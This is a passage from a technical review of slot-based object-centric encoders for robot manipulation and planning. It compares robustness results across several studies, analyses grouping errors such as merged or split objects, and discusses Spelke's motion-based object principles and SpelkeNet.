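The version without slots had five times as many parameters as SOLD, so a lack of parameters does not explain its failure. SOLD's lead over other methods varied between tasks. For reaching the odd object, SOLD scored 91.8% and the next best method 31.4%, a difference too large to be due to chance. For lifting it, SOLD scored 56.4% and DreamerV3 33.9%, but the standard deviations across three training runs were 25 and 36 points. For pushing, DreamerV3 was only about 11 points behind SOLD.

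SOLD supports the claim that slots help an agent work out which object a relational goal refers to. It provides little evidence about larger scenes, because the tests used the same range of object counts as training. As in the cube experiments, the reward came from true positions.

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, go further with planning over slots. Their method, COMET, searches a tree of possible action sequences, using a world model to predict the slots that each action would lead to. It also learns a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each slot, which scales how much attention the slots pay to one another and how much they influence the decision. The decision attends to a slot in proportion to its score α. Two slots attend to each other in proportion to

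α_i α_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j)

Suppose the red and green cubes each score 0.9 and the blue one scores 0.1. The factor is 0.82 between red and green and 0.18 between red and blue, so the blue cube hardly affects how the network relates the other two. In a larger scene, this could keep irrelevant cubes from taking attention away from the relevant ones, the error that δ measures in the theorem. Vakhitov and colleagues call the scores "causality scores" but warn that they are learned weights and don't identify causes.

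Across eight tasks, including the four from Yoon and colleagues, COMET scored higher on average than the other methods early in training. This suggests that the agent learns quickly, but it doesn't show whether the relevance scores stay correct when someone adds ten more cubes. A wrong score would hide an object needed for the goal.

### When the slots themselves recombine

All these agents depend on an encoder that still gives each object its own slot when familiar objects appear in a new arrangement. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a model trained without labels must find the true objects. The proof assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object and that no object divides into parts that share no information. Under these assumptions, if the model's slots lose no information about the image and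 no two slots affect the same pixel, each slot describes exactly one object. The proof doesn't determine the order of the slots or how each slot encodes its object. A slot may therefore record position in any form, and the agent still has to learn how to infer "left of" from it.

In 2024, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues took up new combinations in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. They assume that the decoder draws a picture from each slot separately and adds the pictures up. Suppose a red and a green cube can each stand in three places, in separate rows so that they never overlap. That makes nine arrangements. Training on five is enough to determine the other four, if the five show red in every place with green in the middle, and green in every place with red on the left. For example:

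image(red right, green left) = image(red right, green middle) + image(red left, green left) − image(red left, green middle)

So a decoder of this kind draws unseen arrangements correctly. The encoder may still fail on them, because training constrains it only on images it has seen. For example, it might put both cubes into one slot. To prevent this, Wiedemer and colleagues add a training step that combines slots from different images, has the decoder draw the result, and requires the encoder to recover the same slots from the drawing.

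Several of these conditions fail on real tables. If the red cube stands in front of the green one, the pixels along the edge depend on both cubes, and adding their pictures would give a mixture of red and green where only red should be visible. A shadow that the red cube casts on the green one also makes pixels depend on both cubes, even if the cubes don't overlap in the image. Slot attention's usual decoder does not simply add pictures either, because its masks must sum to one at each pixel, so each slot's mask depends on the others. The condition on parts fails when a user counts a tray of loose screws as one object, because each screw can move by itself.

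The training data also has to include each object in every state it can take, so the guarantee doesn't cover a cube in a new colour. Both proofs assume a fixed number of slots. They apply to a red cube in a new place beside a green one, but not to a scene with a fourth cube.

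## Tests with new colours, shapes, backgrounds and clutter

Neither of those proofs covers a cube in a colour missing from the training images. The meaning of "red cube left of green cube" does not change when someone swaps the tablecloth, dims the lamp or puts a mug beside the cubes. An agent with slots should handle such changes well, because a change to one thing on the table should affect only the slot that describes it. But many recent encoders compute their slots from the features of a network such as DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, and those features may already be insensitive to changes in tablecloth or lighting. If such an agent succeeds, the reason may be the features rather than the slots.

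### One changed object, or a changed image

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether changing one object affects only that object's slot. They trained four kinds of object-centric encoder, including slot attention, on five sets of computer-generated images. They then altered the images and measured how well each encoder still separated the objects. They also trained a small network to predict an object's properties, such as position, size and shape, from its slot.

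In some tests, Dittadi and colleagues altered a single object, giving it a new colour, a new shape or a texture taken from the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. The encoders usually separated the objects about as well as before, but did moderately worse with some new textures. The small network predicted the properties of the unaltered objects almost as accurately as before, but often did much worse on the altered one. For new colours and textures, colour and material were left out of the scoring, so the drop in accuracy was in properties that had not changed. Repainting the blue cube should therefore do little harm to a goal about the red and green ones, but repainting the red cube may make the agent's information about that cube's position less accurate.

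Retraining the small network on slots from the altered images barely helped, which suggests that the slots themselves had lost the information. Retraining only the policy while keeping the encoder fixed may run into the same problem.

Changes to the whole image had mixed effects. Covering part of the scene with a grey square hardly affected how well the encoders separated objects, but cropping the image and enlarging the middle, which makes every object bigger, often made separation much worse. The scenes were all simple and synthetic, and no agent acted in them.

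### An unfamiliar cube on the table

Haramati and colleagues tested a complete agent in the same way. They trained it to push a red, a green and a blue cube to the positions shown in a goal image, then altered the cubes without training it further. Each row of the table covers 400 goals for each of three training runs.

| Change to the cubes | Attempts with every cube in place | Share of cubes in place |
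|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| Star-shaped | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 times as long | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| Twice as long | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 1.5 times as long and as wide | 31.6% | 63.5% |
| Twice as long and as wide | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Colours new to the policy | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| Colours new to the policy and the encoder | 55.0% | 81.0% |
| A twentieth of the weight | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| 10 times the weight | 88.1% | 94.5% |
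| 20 times the weight | 75.1% | 87.6% |

New colours don't change how the cubes must be pushed, so the large drop in those rows comes from errors in identifying the cubes. Haramati and colleagues examined how the encoder, Deep Latent Particles, reconstructed the scenes. It had been trained on cubes in six colours, and it represented any other colour as the nearest training colour. Brown became green, orange became yellow and pink became purple.

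They suggest two ways in which this leads to failure. One is the shading problem mentioned earlier, which can give the same cube different colours in the goal image and on the table. The other is that two different cubes may end up with the same colour. For example, if a brown and a green cube are both represented as green, the policy cannot tell which belongs where in the goal image. This could also explain the odd result that the agent did better with colours the encoder had never seen than with colours it had seen, since success would depend on whether the combination of colours on one table keeps the cubes distinguishable.

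About 62 of 100 attempts with colours new to the policy failed, leaving about 82 cubes out of place, or 1.3 per failed attempt. Swapping two cubes puts both out of place, so swaps can explain at most about three in ten failures. Usually only one cube was out of place, as one would expect if the policy had failed to match it to its counterpart in the goal image.

When the blocks were twice as long and twice as wide as the cubes, failed attempts left an average of 2.2 of the three blocks out of place. The encoder redrew each large block as several familiar cubes side by side, but the block could still be identified by its colour. The failures probably came from pushing, since each block covers four times the area of a cube and moves differently on contact. A star about the size of a cube moves much like one, and the encoder redrew it as a cube.

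Changing the cubes' weight had the least effect. Haramati and colleagues explain that their policy chooses each movement from its current observation, so it does not have to predict exactly how far a heavy cube will slide.

### New textures, light and clutter

The cubes in these tests stood on the same simulated table throughout. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, instead changed the surroundings, in simulation and on a real Franka robot arm. They compared several pretrained encoders, freezing each one and training only the policy. The policy was always the same transformer network, which took in the encoder's output, the robot's joint information and a written instruction, and learned to copy 50 demonstrations per task.

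The encoders pass different numbers of vectors to the policy. DINOv2 and Theia, a network trained to imitate several other vision networks, pass 196, one per image patch. ResNet-50, an older network trained to classify photographs, passes 49. VC-1 and R3M, which learned partly or wholly from first-person video of people, each pass a single vector for the whole image. The slot encoder, a version of DINOSAUR, groups DINOv2's features into 10 slots and carries them from frame to frame. Chapin and colleagues trained its grouping layer once on ordinary photographs and once on robot video.

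The simulated tests used MetaWorld, a benchmark of tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer. The real tasks were stacking bowls in a pan, putting a screwdriver in a drawer, putting cans in a bin and placing plates in a rack. The table gives success rates after each kind of change.

| Encoder | MetaWorld, distractors | MetaWorld, textures | MetaWorld, lighting | Real arm, distractors | Real arm, textures |
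|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots, trained on robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |
| Slots, trained on photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| VC-1 | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| R3M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots did best with new textures and new lighting. On the real arm, slots trained on robot video averaged 41% success across the two changes, compared with 12% for ResNet-50 and 7% for DINOv2. In the original setting, the slots succeeded in 56% of attempts and ResNet-50 did about as well, so testing only there would not have shown the difference between them.

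The real-robot figures come from 12 attempts per task for each change, or 48 for each entry in the table. The three averages correspond to about 39, 12 and 7 successes in 96 attempts. A gap of 39 to 12 is too large to be luck, but the gap between the two slot encoders could be. With 48 attempts, a measured rate of 37% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 51%. In simulation, Chapin and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task for each of three training runs.

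Clutter was harder for the slots. With distractors in MetaWorld, policies using slots trained on photographs succeeded in 21% of attempts, and policies using Theia in 65%. Theia imitates several networks, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Chapin and colleagues think this helps the policy ignore patches unrelated to the instruction. They attribute the slots' drop in success to distractors sharing a slot with the object the robot needs, and found that using more slots reduced the drop. Training on robot video raised the slots' success rate with distractors from 21% to 46%, but lowered it with new textures from 48% to 36%. Theia no longer had an advantage on the real arm.

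All these figures are success rates for whole tasks, so they do not separate failures of reference from failures of skill.

### Whether grouping deserves the credit

The comparison between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs comes closest to isolating the effect of grouping, because both use the same frozen network and the slot encoder only adds layers on top. In MetaWorld, these layers raised success from 27% to 48% with new textures and from 52% to 71% with new lighting, but lowered it from 39% to 21% with distractors. On the real arm, average success rose from 7% to 28%. However, the added layers also received their own training, and they reduce the policy's input from 196 vectors to 10. A shorter input gives a policy fewer accidental details to learn from its 50 demonstrations, whether or not the vectors correspond to objects.

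The size of the gain also depends on how one uses DINOv2. In *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) ran much the same MetaWorld test with DINOv2's single summary vector, because they had found that it always worked better than the patches. DINOv2 averaged 18% over the three changes. In the 2026 study, the same group found the patches consistently better, and DINOv2 averaged 39%. Slots trained on photographs averaged 46% both times, so their lead fell from 28 points to 7.

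The 2025 study also tested a real low-cost robot arm on five tasks, with 10 attempts at each. A VideoSAUR encoder trained on robot video succeeded in 50% of attempts with new textures and 58% with new lighting, compared with 28% and 22% for Theia. With distractors, Theia succeeded in 32% of attempts and the best slot encoder in 28%, or 16 successes against 14. Slots again helped more with changes in appearance than with clutter.

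In *STORM*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026) provide evidence that a short input is not enough. When they trained a grouping layer from scratch on the robot demonstrations, along with the policy, average success in MetaWorld was 69.0% in familiar scenes and 32.5% after changes. DINOv2 without slots did better, at 73.8% and 39.6%. When they trained the layer on labelled photographs first and then froze it, success was 74.4% and 48.4%. The policy received slots in both cases, so the gain depended on what the grouping layer had learned beforehand.

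STORM also uses the instruction to direct the grouping. For the goal about the cubes, a language tool would pick out the nouns, and a text encoder would turn each object's name into the starting value of a slot. Another slot starts from the words "robot arm". During pretraining, a contrastive loss trains each named slot to cover the part of the image that matches its name, which links terms in the goal to regions of the scene before the policy acts. The grouping layer and the policy then continue to train on the robot's data, but the policy's errors do not alter the slots.

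| Encoder | MetaWorld, familiar | MetaWorld, changed | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, changed | Real arm, familiar | Real arm, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 74.8% | 52.3% | 89.6% | 83.1% | 55.2% | 41.9% |
| DINOSAUR | 73.2% | 46.0% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 40.1% | 27.2% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 73.8% | 39.6% | 78.9% | 70.3% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the tasks | 71.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% | 65.3% | 40.2% | 12.4% |
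| Object masks from Segment Anything, with DINOv2 features | 45.8% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the real arm, DINOSAUR and the further-trained DINOv2 were equally good in the familiar setting, at 40%. After the changes, DINOSAUR kept 27.2% and DINOv2 12.4%. This is the best evidence here that grouping adds robustness beyond what pretrained features supply, although it rests on 15 attempts per task. (The 0.1% for frozen DINOv2 is too low to be a rate from so few attempts and is best taken as close to zero.)

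On LIBERO, whose scenes contain many objects, the differences in robustness are small. The changes lowered STORM's score by 6.5 points, DINOSAUR's by 4.1 and frozen DINOv2's by 8.6. STORM already led in the familiar scenes, so naming the objects seems to have improved the policy in general.

Some of the benefit also comes from giving the policy explicit positions. Adding the centre of each slot's mask as a position raised STORM's score from 64.4% to 74.8% in familiar MetaWorld scenes and from 45.5% to 52.3% in changed ones.

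Masks from Segment Anything performed badly in all the tests, which is a reason for caution about using a segmenter for goals stated in words. In the *Spotlighting* study, Chapin and colleagues attributed this to missing coordinates, masks that change erratically from frame to frame, and slow computation. The object-centric baselines in the STORM tests received mask centres, so missing coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. Neither study used SAM 3, whose tracking might make the masks more consistent between frames.

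### Planning without slots

The policies in Chapin and colleagues' studies learned by copying demonstrations. A planner with a world model uses its features differently, because it needs them both to predict the future and to measure the distance to the goal. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built such a planner without any grouping. A frozen DINOv2 turns each image into patch features z. From recordings of an agent's movements, a transformer learns to predict the next image's features from the last few images and actions, by minimising

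L = ‖p(z_{t−H}, …, z_t, a_{t−H}, …, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

where p is the transformer's prediction, a the actions and H the number of earlier images it uses. The model never has to redraw an image, and it learns nothing about particular tasks or rewards.

To reach a goal image, the planner samples many action sequences and predicts where each would lead. It ranks them by ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal image. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, samples new ones near them and repeats. The planner compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the goal image, so it doesn't need to work out which patches correspond.

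This cost weights every image patch equally, which could be a weakness when the background changes. Suppose an image has 200 patches and the red cube covers four. The cube then accounts for 2% of the terms in the cost, and a tablecloth laid after the goal photograph would change most of the others. With four slots, for the cube, the arm, another object and the background, the cube accounts for a quarter of the terms, and ideally the tablecloth changes only the background term.

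Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether slots are more robust by comparing their slot world model with DINO-WM and with LeWM, a world model that represents the image as a single vector and learns its encoder from scratch. They trained each model in one setting and then changed one factor at a time. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, they changed the colours, sizes and shapes of things and added a distractor. In OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves one cube, they changed the colours of the arm, the cube and the floor, the size of the cube, the light and the camera angle.

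In PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rates when the objects' colours changed, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. All three models struggled with a new background colour. In OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates under every change, but LeWM fell almost to the level of random actions when the background colour or camera angle changed. Random actions succeed 48% of the time in that environment, so the drop in success rate can understate how much worse a model has become.

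Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. DINO-WM's results were close to the slot model's, which supports this, but LeWM lacks both the pretraining and the separate patches of DINO-WM, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM may come partly from its use of DINOv3, a newer network than the DINOv2 in DINO-WM.

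All three models failed when the shapes changed, for example when an L or a square replaced the T. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to contact, because a block with different edges moves differently when pushed. Haramati and colleagues' agent handled stars far better, but a star moves much like a cube, and the goals did not require a particular angle. Their agent could also correct itself at every step, whereas the three models' planners carried out 25 steps before planning again. Training on a single shape probably also contributed to the failures. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on tasks with varied object shapes and report higher success than with earlier world models.

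When a planner's goal is a photograph of a scene with one block, pretrained patches provide most of the robustness that slots do. But neither PushT nor OGBench-Cube requires the agent to tell one block from another. Haramati and colleagues' colour test does, and its agent used slots with an encoder trained only on images of its own simulated table. Pretrained features might distinguish orange from yellow, which that encoder failed to do, and slots would record which cube had which colour. None of these studies tested pretrained features and slots together on a table of cubes in unfamiliar colours.

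## When the encoder groups the scene wrongly

In the tests so far, researchers mostly changed the scene and measured how well the agent performed. An encoder can also group a familiar scene wrongly. It may put two objects into one slot, spread one object over several slots, or draw boundaries that don't match any object. The policy receives only the slots, which don't show whether the grouping is wrong. The harm depends on the kind of error.

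### Two cubes in one slot

The clearest case is an encoder comparison by Haramati and colleagues, who replaced Deep Latent Particles with slot attention, kept the policy network and retrained the agent. With one cube on the table, the two encoders worked equally well. With two cubes, the slot-attention agent succeeded in about 0% of attempts, although its reward rose moderately during training. It failed because both cubes often shared one slot, and it had learned to push both to the point midway between their targets.

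Haramati and colleagues suggest that this is the best an agent can do if it can infer only one location for the two cubes. An example supports this. Suppose the goal image shows the red cube at (10, 20) and the blue cube at (50, 20), measured in centimetres from the left and front edges of the table, and their shared slot records the average position, (30, 20). Many other goal images would produce the same slot. The cubes could be swapped, or either cube could be at (30, 0) with the other at (30, 40). If these four arrangements are equally likely, the red cube's target is equally likely to be any of the four points.

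The reward is the negative average distance between the cubes and their true targets, so the agent should leave the red cube where its average distance to the four points is smallest.

| Where the red cube ends up | To (10, 20) | To (50, 20) | To (30, 0) | To (30, 40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20), its true target | 0 | 40 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| (20, 20) | 10 | 30 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
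| (30, 20), the midpoint | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |

No other point does better than the midpoint, and the same holds for the blue cube. This depends on the agent's uncertainty about the direction. If it knew that the targets were (10, 20) and (50, 20) but not which cube belonged where, every point on the line between them would give an average of 20, and the midpoint would have no advantage.

The example also shows how reward can rise while success stays at zero. Suppose the red cube starts at (50, 0) and the blue one at (10, 40), so each is 44.7 centimetres from its target. Pushing both to the midpoint leaves each about 20 centimetres from its target, which more than halves the penalty. But an attempt succeeds only if every cube is within roughly a cube's radius of its target.

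The agent could push cubes, as the test with one cube showed, so the problem is what its goal refers to. More training would only make it push cubes to the midpoint more reliably. A reward computed from such slots could be worse than one computed from the true distances. If the cubes stood at (30, 0) and (30, 40), their shared slot would match the goal slot exactly, and the agent would earn full reward for leaving each cube 28 centimetres from its target.

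Merging also breaks the test for "red cube left of green cube". If one slot describes both cubes, the test checks whether that slot's horizontal position is less than itself, so it fails wherever the cubes are.

The size of the slots probably matters more to the merging than their number. Each slot held 64 numbers, which is plenty for describing two cubes. A shortage of slots cannot explain the merging, because the encoder had ten for two cubes, an arm and a table. Haramati and colleagues trained it several times and kept the run that separated objects best, but no run separated the cubes consistently. The Deep Latent Particles encoder had 24 particles, each with only four numbers for appearance. Haramati and colleagues credit the number of particles and the limit on appearance with preventing particles from covering more than one cube.

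### One object in several slots

The encoder can also make the opposite error and split one object into several. In the earlier test with enlarged blocks, it redrew each large block as several cubes. Haramati and colleagues call this an interesting form of generalization for reconstructing images, but say it does not let the policy infer how the block will move.

Splitting an object harms the matching when the encoder splits it differently in the scene and in the goal image. Suppose a red block 12 centimetres long is centred at 40 centimetres, and the goal image shows it centred at 20. If the encoder always cuts the block into halves, the scene slots are at 37 and 43 and the goal slots are at 17 and 23. Both halves need to move 20 centimetres left, which puts the block in the right place. If the encoder keeps the block whole in the goal image, there is one goal slot at 20. A rule that pairs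 this slot with the left half stops when the left half reaches 20, which leaves the block 3 centimetres off. Under one-to-one matching, the right half must also be paired with a goal slot and may get the green cube's, so the agent would try to send the two halves of the block to different places.

Splitting may still do less damage than merging, because the object's information remains in the slots and a policy with attention can recombine it. In the block-pushing task of Nazirjonov and colleagues, VideoSAUR split objects and mixed them with the background, yet success was only ten points lower than with SlotContrast's cleaner slots. However, that scene contains only one block, so its pieces could not be confused with another block's.

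### Slots that follow no object

Some encoders divide the image into stripes or tiles, as slot attention did in one of its training runs. Suppose four slots each cover a vertical stripe of a table one metre wide. A red cube at 30 centimetres and a green one at 45 both fall in the second stripe, so they share a slot. If the arm pushes the red cube to 20, it moves into the first stripe and a different slot describes it. The centres of the masks stay at 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 wherever the cubes move, so positions computed from the masks are useless for locating the cubes. The contents of the slots do change, and a policy could learn from them as it can from image patches, but with much less detail.

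This failure is typical of realistic images. *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023) examines whether existing unsupervised methods can segment generic objects in single photographs at all. It shows slot attention separating simple objects perfectly in three synthetic images but clearly failing on three real ones.

Pretrained features such as DINO's help, as DINOSAUR showed on ordinary photographs, but they introduce a different error. DINO learned to give similar features to things of the same kind, and Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues found in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) that segmentation based on its features tends to merge neighbouring objects of the same category. They tested DINO's attention maps rather than slots, but DINOSAUR groups features from the same network. A row of similar cubes is therefore a hard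 case for it, even though its training images look nothing like coloured blocks.

Shadows cause a less obvious error. An arm's shadow moves whenever the arm does, so one slot can describe both. Suppose the gripper covers 300 pixels centred at 40 centimetres, and its shadow covers 100 pixels centred at 60. The centre of the shared mask is then (300 × 40 + 100 × 60) / 400, or 45. If someone moves the lamp so that the shadow falls at 20, the centre shifts to 35, although the gripper has not moved. A policy could learn to correct for a constant offset, but that correction would be wrong once the lamp has moved.

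### Clutter and the number of slots

In tests with distractors, Chapin and colleagues looked at how the slots divided the scenes as clutter increased. The slots for the background and the robot's arm stayed much the same, but features of the distractors leaked into the slots for the target object or the gripper.

This leads to a different mistake from the one with two cubes, where the agent trained with merged slots and learned a compromise. Here the policy learned from demonstrations without distractors, so it acts as if the slot described only the target. If the target covers four patches centred at 20 centimetres and a distractor in the same slot covers four patches centred at 60, the slot's centre is at 40, and the robot may reach for an empty spot.

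One remedy is to add slots. Chapin and colleagues tested this with their encoder, which they had trained with 10 slots on robot video. They froze the encoder, extracted 4, 7, 10, 14, 16 or 20 slots from each image, and trained a separate policy for each number. They tested the policies in MetaWorld, with and without distractors.

With 4 slots, the policy succeeded in 34% of attempts with distractors, because the robot, the target, the goal and the distractors had to share slots. With 10 slots, it succeeded in 76% of attempts in familiar scenes and 46% with distractors. With 20 slots, success with distractors rose to 60%, but success in familiar scenes fell to about 61%, a drop that had already appeared at 14 slots.

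With 20 slots, clutter hardly affects success, but the policy does worse in uncluttered scenes than it does with 10. If a share p of the robot's scenes contains distractors, average success is (76 − 30p)% with 10 slots and (61 − p)% with 20. These are equal when p is about 0.52, so 20 slots are better only if more than about half the scenes are cluttered. This threshold is rough, because the 46% success rate for 10 slots in cluttered scenes had a spread of 14 points.

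Chapin and colleagues give two reasons for the loss in familiar scenes. The extra slots may split relevant objects into parts, and the policy has to find the useful vectors in a larger set. The experiment does not separate these effects, since both varied together. The encoder was also trained only with 10 slots, and one trained with 20 might divide plain scenes differently.

No fixed number of slots can suit every scene. A plain scene might contain four things: the robot, a target, a place to put it and the background. Adding eight distractors makes twelve, so with ten slots some things must share. With twenty slots, the plain scene leaves sixteen spare, which the encoder tends to fill with parts of objects. Even the right number doesn't guarantee one slot per object, as the two cubes with ten slots showed. The number of things in a scene also depends on what someone wants to do there.

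### What the image leaves open

Suppose two users have the same photograph of a closed jar on a table. One wants the jar in the cupboard, and the other wants its lid on a tray. The first goal needs a slot for the whole jar, while the second needs one for the lid. An encoder that receives only the image returns the same slots for both users, so if it divides the scene in only one way, at least one of them gets the wrong slots.

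Training by reconstruction does not determine which user that is. Two encoders could both redraw the photograph exactly, and so both have a loss of zero, even if one describes the lid and the glass in separate slots and the other describes them together. In practice one loss will be slightly lower, but the difference depends on things like how many numbers a slot holds, which is unrelated to cupboards or trays.

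If the encoder divides the scene more finely, an agent that wants the jar can still move the lid and the glass together if it knows that they belong together, but the slots do not contain that information. There is also no natural place to stop dividing, since the lid has a rim, a label and a printed letter on the label. Chapin and colleagues' experiment suggests that the extra parts hurt performance even when the policy can train on them. The other option is to make the division depend on the goal, as a prompt to SAM 3 does. The argument then no longer applies, because the encoder receives more than the image.

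A third reply is that the world itself divides into units, but a single photograph doesn't show this because nothing in it moves. Haramati and colleagues make the related point that an encoder can hardly learn from still images that their robot's jointed arm is one thing and the cubes are separate things, because the difference lies in how they move.

### Grouping by what moves together

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke worked out the best-known version of this idea. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, proposes that young infants divide the surfaces they see into objects according to four principles:

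- **Cohesion:** two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- **Boundedness:** two points lie on different objects only if no such path links them.
- **Rigidity:** if the surfaces can be interpreted as moving rigidly, infants interpret them that way, so two surfaces with different rigid motions belong to different objects.
- **No action at a distance:** separated objects move independently if such an interpretation exists, so two surfaces that move rigidly together belong to one object, unless there is a visible gap.

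Points count as connected if they are neighbours in depth as well as in the view, and stay neighbours as they move. Spelke argues that continuity follows from cohesion, since points that must stay connected throughout cannot jump from one place to another. Spelke (1994) later lists the principles as cohesion, continuity and contact.

The evidence comes from looking times, since infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. In one set of experiments, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden until they lost interest. They then saw either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. If the two visible ends had moved together, the infants looked longer at the broken rod, as if they had taken the first one to be whole. This held even when the visible parts differed in colour and texture. If the rod had stood still, they looked equally long at both.

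Three-month-olds also took two touching, motionless objects of different colours, textures and shapes to be one unit. Infants of about this age perceived two objects when one moved relative to the other, even if they stayed in contact. Such an infant would see a red cube pressed against a green one as a single object until one of them moved. The encoders in this report do nearly the reverse, since most rely on appearance and learn from images in which little moves.

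Another experiment is relevant to robots with a camera on the arm. Infants in a moving chair did not perceive a stationary rod as connected, even though its image shifted across their view. They did when the rod moved with the chair and its image stayed still. Their perception depended on the rod's movement in the room rather than in the image.

Computer vision researchers have since turned the idea into methods. In *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) used motion to train a network to predict which pairs of points in a still image belong together. They reported that it substantially outperformed earlier self-supervised methods, including on real images of robots at work.

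Venkatesh and colleagues' 2025 system, SpelkeNet, imagines the motion instead. It is a network with seven billion parameters, trained on internet videos to predict how each part of an image will move. To find an object, the user chooses a point and the system applies a "virtual poke", a small displacement of the image at that point. The network then predicts how the rest of the scene would move, on the assumption that the camera stays still. The system repeats this for several pokes and computes a score for every location u:

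score(u) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · d_r(u)

Here f_r is the r-th poke, d_r(u) is the predicted movement at u, and R is the number of pokes. Suppose each poke moves the red cube by 10 pixels in some direction. A point on the same cube that moves 9 pixels the same way contributes 90, and a point on the table contributes 0. The green cube may also move in some predictions, but if its direction is unrelated to the pokes, its contributions cancel out. The region that scores above a cut-off is the object.

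To test this, the researchers built SpelkeBench, a set of 500 photographs with masks for things that move as a unit. Given a point on each object, SpelkeNet produced masks with an average overlap of 0.68 with the labelled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. SAM 2 scored 0.62 and DINOv2 scored 0.49. SAM 2 often picked out logos, printed designs and parts of objects that do not move by themselves.

Without the points, SAM 2 found 62% of the labelled objects and SpelkeNet found 46%, but only 11% of SAM 2's segments matched a labelled object, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's. A robot that used SAM 2's segments as slots would have most objects among many fragments, while one that used SpelkeNet's would have fewer fragments but would miss more than half the objects. The benchmark somewhat favours SpelkeNet, because the researchers chose images that fit the definition their system implements. They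 showed that the segments improve edited photographs, but they did not test them on a robot.

### A drawer and a heap of rice

Spelke's principles handle some of the errors above well. They exclude stripes, because a stripe contains points that move separately. They also exclude shadows. Shadows blend when they meet and break apart when they pass from one surface to another, which violates cohesion (Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke, 1998). Shadows also move with an object that they may not touch, which violates contact. But an encoder that groups image patches only by common motion would still group the arm with its shadow. The infants Spelke studied group surfaces in three dimensions, where a shadow has no surface of its own, so measuring depth should help the encoder separate the two.

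A closed drawer in a cabinet is harder to group because its front touches the frame and nothing moves. By the principle of boundedness, the drawer and the cabinet are one object until someone pulls the drawer open. A system that imagines pulling the handle has to consider that the pull might open the drawer or drag the whole cabinet. Venkatesh and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with a person's hand, which can move by itself or with the whole body.

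SpelkeNet averages over such outcomes and then applies a cut-off to choose which pixels belong to the segment. Suppose the cabinet moves with the drawer in 40% of the predictions, so the drawer front scores 1, the rest of the cabinet 0.4 and the wall 0. The cut-off is set by Otsu's rule, which finds the value that best separates the scores into two groups, taking into account how many pixels have each score. If the drawer front fills 10% of the image and the rest of the cabinet 50%, the cut-off falls below 0.4 and the segment is the whole cabinet. If the camera shows less of the cabinet, so that the rest of the cabinet fills only 5%, the cut-off falls above 0.4 and the segment is the drawer front. The segment therefore changes with the camera's framing, even though the cabinet and the goal are the same.

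*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) proposes keeping the scores instead of applying a cutoff, because two parts may move together in one scene and separately in another. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) goes some way towards this by extracting both whole objects and the jointed parts within them. The robot then has separate slots for the drawer and the cabinet. It can use the drawer slot for "open the drawer" and the cabinet slot for "push the cabinet against the wall".

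Motion thus provides candidates, and something else has to select among them. Spelke accepts that her principles cannot separate a horse from its rider while the two move together, and she expects people to do so by recognising horses and riders. She argues that the principles still narrow the choice, since no object could consist of the rider's head and a tree behind it. But motion can leave much undecided. A straight push on the jar's closed lid moves the whole jar, so a system that imagines only straight pushes would probably not identify the lid as a separate object until someone had unscrewed it.

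Venkatesh and colleagues found that poking the bottom object in a stack also picks out everything resting on it. If a red cube stands on a green one, a poke at the green cube would return both, while a poke at the red cube would return only the red one. Grouping the two cubes correctly predicts what will move, but a slot for "the green cube" would then include the red one.

The approach fails more completely on a heap of rice, because a finger pushed into the heap moves only the grains nearby. SpelkeNet predicted similarly local motion for cloth and plastic covers, but predicted that laptops and cardboard boxes would move as wholes. Each poke at a heap would therefore pick out a different patch around the finger. Treating each grain as an object instead would require thousands of slots, far more than any of these encoders has.

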